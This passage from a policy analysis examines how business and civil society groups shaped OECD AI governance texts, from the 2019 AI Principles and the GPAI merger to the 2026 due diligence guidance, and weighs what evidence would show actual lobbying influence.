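The merger formally weakened both industry and civil society, but civil society probably lost more. Its seat on the Steering Committee had made it industry's equal despite its small numbers, and open applications had helped people without a strong organisation behind them. Business at OECD can make up for the loss of a vote by sending more staff to meetings, which CSISAC can seldom do. Small AI firms outside the business federations are in much the same position as small charities.

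The votes they lost, however, were only about GPAI's own projects. In return, both sides can now speak in a body with a direct link to the OECD's policy work, which the old GPAI lacked. If governments take their advice, they may have more influence as observers than they had as committee members voting on projects such as a dataset.

### The partnership in 2026

According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the partnership has grown to 46 countries and the EU, and its Expert Community to more than 500 people. The OECD does not appear to have published a breakdown of these experts by sector, so the 2023 comparison between industry and civil society cannot be repeated. The total is also uncertain, since the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* gives more than 240 experts and 44 countries, though those figures may be older.

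The same OECD description of GPAI mentions business and civil society as members of the Steering Group but leaves out trade unions, which the 2024 concept note included. The membership may have changed, or the description may just give a shortened list.

The three centres are supporting nine projects under the separate brand in 2026. One helps public institutions share their data, and another connects AI developers with owners of potential training data. Companies have an interest in both projects, whether or not their staff sit on a committee.

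GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Applicants must show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Civil society observers can comment on whether a country meets this condition, but the member governments decide by consensus.

The co-chairs' summary of the meeting (GPAI, 2026) lists priorities including AI agents, data on computing capacity and a toolkit for governments. It also calls for more participation in the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. Stakeholder groups and experts attended, but the summary attributes all of these priorities to ministers and heads of delegation.

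## What business and civil society obtained in the texts

The OECD's 2019 Principles cover most of the subjects that civil society groups raised during the drafting, but contain none of the three firmest limits those groups proposed. The Principles largely match the flexible, pro-innovation policy that business organisations wanted. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI due diligence has the broad scope civil society wanted, but omits much of the specific wording it sought. In each text, some of the missing wording would have put pressure on governments, so company influence may not explain all the omissions.

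### The content of the 2019 Principles

The five principles in the OECD Recommendation apply mainly to "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in an AI system's life, including organisations that deploy or operate one:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: pursue uses of AI that benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- Human-centred values and fairness: respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights.
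- Transparency and explainability: tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and help those it affects to understand the outcome and challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety: keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, keep their decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.
- Accountability: answer for the proper functioning of systems and for respecting the other principles.

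Under the five recommendations, governments should invest in research and open datasets, support digital infrastructure and data sharing, and adapt their regulation to encourage innovation and competition. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

The five principles use "should" throughout, and four of them contain a qualification about the context and the "state of art". A company that gives a thin explanation could therefore argue that it has met the transparency principle because current technology allows nothing better.

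### The civil society proposals

CSISAC's side had a detailed alternative, the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Public Voice, EPIC's project for involving civil society in internet policy, published the guidelines on 23 October, a month after AIGO's first meeting and before its other three. They set out two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two bans, and The Public Voice wanted countries to adopt them in national law.

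On 19 November, EPIC's Marc Rotenberg, a member of AIGO, took the guidelines to a meeting of senior officials from OECD countries in Paris. EPIC reported that he urged the countries to endorse them, as more than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations had already done.

| Universal Guidelines | Closest wording in the 2019 Principles | What the Principles lack |
|---|---|---|
| Right to transparency | Plain information on the factors and logic behind an outcome | An individual right, and access to the techniques used |
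| Right to human determination | "Capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard | A right to a final decision by a person |
| Identification | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Public naming of the institution responsible |
| Fairness | Respect for non-discrimination and fairness; management of bias | A firm duty to prevent unfair bias |
| Assessment and accountability | Risk management at each stage; accountability for proper functioning | Evaluation as a condition of deployment |
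| Accuracy, reliability and validity | Systems should be robust and function appropriately | Separate duties on accuracy and validity |
| Data quality | Traceable datasets; public support for representative open data | A duty to assure the quality of all input data |
| Public safety | No unreasonable safety risk | Specific duties for systems that control physical devices |
| Cybersecurity | Secure systems; management of digital security risks | Little of substance |
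| Ban on secret profiling | None | The ban |
| Ban on unitary scoring | None | The ban |
| Duty to terminate | None | The duty |

Nine of the Public Voice's twelve points have some counterpart in the OECD text, nearly always a weaker one. The closest match is the phrase "human determination", which the Public Voice proposed as a right and the OECD text mentions as one possible safeguard. The transparency wording is also close, since both texts refer to the "factors" and the "logic" behind a decision. But in its explanatory memorandum, the Public Voice traces its transparency point to existing privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Government officials also knew those laws and could have written similar wording without help from CSISAC.

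The points missing from the Recommendation are the ones that would have restricted what governments and other institutions could do. One was a ban on unitary scoring, in which a government assigns each citizen or resident a single general-purpose number. Rotenberg (2018), in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, told the officials that this ban was "perhaps the most important principle" in the guidelines, and pointed to China's social credit system as a warning. Another was the termination duty, which would have required an institution to shut down a system that humans could no longer control. The closest the Recommendation comes is part of a definition, which notes that the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is in operation but leaves that decision to the operator.

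Companies had little obvious reason to fight the ban on unitary scoring, because it applied only to national governments. The Public Voice left private scores out, reasoning that competition and regulation might limit them. A ban on secret profiling would have threatened companies more, because it covered any institution and some firms make money from detailed profiles of their users. However, no company appears to have publicly opposed either ban.

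The format of the Principles may explain the gaps just as well. The Recommendation contains no prohibitions, so a ban on scoring would have stood out. Governments had begun to settle on this format before AIGO met. At a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's Karine Perset recalled that Japan had encouraged the organisation to study AI after a G7 meeting in 2016. She said the events that followed produced a fairly broad consensus that AI needed "high-level principles".

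All of this concerns the 2019 wording, which governments replaced with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### What business asked for

Business at OECD does not appear to have published a submission on the draft Principles. The nearest substitute is *Expanding Digital Opportunities*, a paper it gave to OECD ambassadors on 15 January 2019, the month of AIGO's third meeting. In it, Business at OECD described the work on AI principles as "critical", because a consensus that included business and civil society could build trust and help new technologies spread. It wanted the OECD to advise against regulating technologies that had not reached "market-maturity". It also asked for more effective research policy, intellectual property protection, better training in digital skills and support for small firms.

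Business delegates had given the digital policy committee a similar message in November 2018. According to *Mixed Messages From Recent Meetings on Global ICT Policy*, by the US Council for International Business (USCIB), they emphasised pro-innovation policy and "business-informed, risk-based approaches" to privacy and security. USCIB is the American federation within Business at OECD.

Much of this has a counterpart in the Recommendation. The preamble refers to the need for a stable policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". The Recommendation calls on governments to consider letting companies test AI systems in controlled conditions, and to pay special attention to small and medium-sized firms. Its principles also cover risk management.

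Business did not get everything it wanted. The Recommendation does not advise against regulating immature technologies, and its preamble allows new approaches where existing rules do not suit AI. The Recommendation mentions intellectual property only in a list of legal frameworks that already apply. It also makes no commitment to let data move freely across borders, a priority in Business at OECD's *Top 10 business priorities* (2019). However, that paper was for the ministers' meeting in May, and officials had settled the Recommendation's text in March.

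The passages on work are the most likely to contain wording that business would not have chosen by itself. They cover labour rights, notice of AI systems in the workplace and a fair transition for workers, "including through social dialogue", which broadly means talks between employers, unions and governments. In its January paper, Business at OECD supported social dialogue but said it was "not an end in itself" and that other models of employee relations could work as well. The unions may therefore have obtained something that employers were lukewarm about, though this does not prove that they overcame opposition. These passages also reflect the concerns of unions more than those of privacy groups.

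USCIB was blunter, telling its members in *Highlighting Key Activities, September, October, November 2018* (2018) that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were playing "influential roles" in AIGO to ensure that the group's recommendations "align with USCIB members' interests". The list of companies makes it likely that Ludovic Péran, the business delegate whose employer in 2018 was uncertain, was already at Google.

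After the Council adopted the text, USCIB (2019) welcomed it, noting that the principles "are not prescriptive" and that its members had contributed to them directly. Two months later, USCIB wrote that experts from the same four companies had "actively shaped" the Recommendation.

These statements are good evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because a federation that depends on its members has an incentive to tell them it is effective. USCIB did not identify any sentence that its experts had written or changed. EPIC's claim that civil society played a key role has the same weakness.

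The companies also had a route through the US government. On 27 September 2018, two days after AIGO's first meeting ended, USCIB's members discussed priorities for the OECD's AI work with officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the White House science office. In October a large group of members met the acting head of the US mission to the OECD. Member governments took the final decision on the Principles, so a company that persuaded American officials did not need to persuade AIGO. Rotenberg tried to use the same route with his speech in Paris, but USCIB could talk to officials at home and in private.

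### From the experts' proposal to the final text

AIGO's technical work is reflected in the Recommendation, which defines an AI system and the stages of its life cycle, the subjects of AIGO's two subgroups. A definition can matter a great deal because it determines which products a rule covers.

The abstract of the OECD paper on AIGO's deliberations does not show which principles the committee kept, softened or dropped, so it does not establish whether the experts or the governments added the qualifications about context and the state of the art. It also does not show which of them left out the bans. If AIGO's final document included the bans, the committee removed them.

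### Business and the application of the Principles

A non-binding text gets much of its practical meaning after adoption, when someone decides what a company should do to be "transparent". The Council wanted a progress report on the committee's practical guidance by the end of 2019, and business soon took part. USCIB's members sent their views on 1 June, ten days after the Council adopted the Recommendation. Staff from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Netflix attended the committee's meeting in July, after which the Secretariat was to revise its draft.

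The larger contribution was the project Meta had suggested. Business at OECD published the results on 29 July 2022 as *Implementing the OECD AI Principles*. In its case study, NEC explained how it checks the quality and robustness of its systems, and IBM discussed how transparency can support accountability. Amazon contributed a framework for thinking through responsible AI. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC presented tools that other organisations could use, so their case studies may also have served as advertising.

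Business at OECD also used the paper to make recommendations to governments, including a "holistic" approach to regulation that involved all stakeholders. The project's findings were also meant for the OECD's public database of tools for trustworthy AI. Companies' accounts of their own practices thus became part of the material that regulators consult.

Such case studies can be useful to a regulator who has never seen how a bank tests a model for bias. But the companies described their own tools, and anyone who derives principles from practice risks treating current practice as the standard, even though the people affected by a system might expect more.

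Civil society does not appear to have had an equivalent role. The OECD post that introduced the project mentions dialogue between all sectors in the ONE AI network, but no parallel study by CSISAC or the unions. These groups had essentially no AI products of their own to write case studies about. With money and access to the companies, they could have studied how the same seven tools worked for customers, employees or people whom a system had turned down.

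### The 2026 due diligence guidance

Due diligence, in the OECD's sense, is the process a company uses to find and deal with harm it may be causing. The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies this process to AI to help companies follow both the AI Principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a broader code of conduct that governments updated in 2023.

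Companies should follow the six steps that the OECD uses in other industries. They adopt a policy on responsible conduct, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, check the results, report on what they have done, and help to put right any damage they have caused. According to OECD Watch, the guidance contains practical actions for each step and covers three groups of companies:

- suppliers of what AI development needs, including finance, hardware, data and code;
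- companies that design, develop and deploy AI systems;
- users of AI in any sector, such as banks, manufacturers, hospitals and universities.

The official process was broader than in 2019. The OECD's digital policy and investment committees oversaw the project, each through a working party. The OECD credits the underlying work to its expert group on AI risk and accountability, which had more than 100 members from governments, civil society, workers' organisations and companies of various sizes. Business at OECD, TUAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch reviewed the guidance and gave feedback.

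After the 2023 update, OECD Watch's members campaigned with unions and other civil society groups for the strongest possible guidance. They welcomed the wide range of companies it covers and its emphasis on consulting affected people at every step, and thought it dealt with matters that many other AI laws and standards miss. OECD Watch now advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints about AI harms and in policy advice.

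OECD Watch was most disappointed that the guidance does not list, with examples, the harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society at large. Without such a list, a company that wants to do little can more easily overlook a problem. It also objected that the guidance does not address governments as users of AI, or as possible "mis-users" under repressive regimes. Finally, it criticised the OECD for only hinting at the weaknesses of other AI standards, especially on consulting affected people and on remedies for victims.

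The foreword has a similar imbalance. It describes the benefits of AI in some detail, citing productivity, healthcare, manufacturing and logistics, but groups the harms under the general term "adverse impacts". OECD Watch may still recover some of what it lost, because the OECD plans to publish online examples that apply the guidance to particular risks and users. OECD Watch intends to press for examples about the most serious risks.

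Business at OECD does not appear to have published an assessment of the guidance. In its general AI paper of February 2026, it asked for rules that follow the level of risk, reflect each company's role in the supply chain and avoid "unnecessary measures". The paper came too late to show what business had requested during the drafting. The guidance fits the first two requests, but the OECD already used a risk-based approach to due diligence, so this match reveals little about lobbying.

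It is also unclear whether business gained from the missing list of harms. Some companies would prefer a vague text because it leaves them more discretion. Others would like a list so that they know what they have to check, and Business at OECD asked in the same paper for as much certainty as possible about the scope of rules. The omission of governments is easier to interpret, because criticism of repressive uses of AI, like the ban on unitary scoring, would have been awkward mainly for states. Companies that sell surveillance systems to governments might also have preferred this omission, but they did not make the final decision.

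### Why a match does not prove influence

Business may have wanted what governments already wanted. According to the OECD's background note to the 2019 Recommendation, the committee itself set out to promote research and preserve incentives to innovate. American officials and companies seem to have had especially similar aims. In *US Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, endorsed the OECD text as a "flexible governance standard" drafted with American leadership.

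Omissions are just as hard to interpret, because the texts require consensus. One member government can block a sentence that every company and every other government would have accepted, and the published text will look the same as if industry opposition had kept it out.

Counting how many requests the texts met also overstates business's success. Business at OECD's published requests were so general that almost any OECD document on innovation would have met several of them. The Public Voice made twelve specific demands, some quite radical for an intergovernmental text, and may not have expected to get them all.

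Drafts and comments would be much better evidence. For the 2019 Principles, the most useful would be AIGO's successive drafts with members' comments, its final document to the committee, national delegations' written comments and the minutes of the special meeting in March. If AIGO proposed a ban on unitary scoring and the committee removed it, governments are responsible. If the ban never got into AIGO's document, the members' comments might show whether company employees or officials objected to it, or whether nobody pressed very hard for it.

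Wording that business liked would support USCIB's account if it first appeared in a comment from IBM and then in the next draft. If the same wording was already in a Japanese or American government paper from before September 2018, the case for company influence in AIGO would be much weaker. Companies might still have lobbied that government earlier, so the notes of USCIB's meetings with American officials would matter too.

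The four stakeholder bodies' feedback on the 2026 guidance and the Secretariat's replies would show whether an earlier draft listed harms and, if so, who asked to remove the list.
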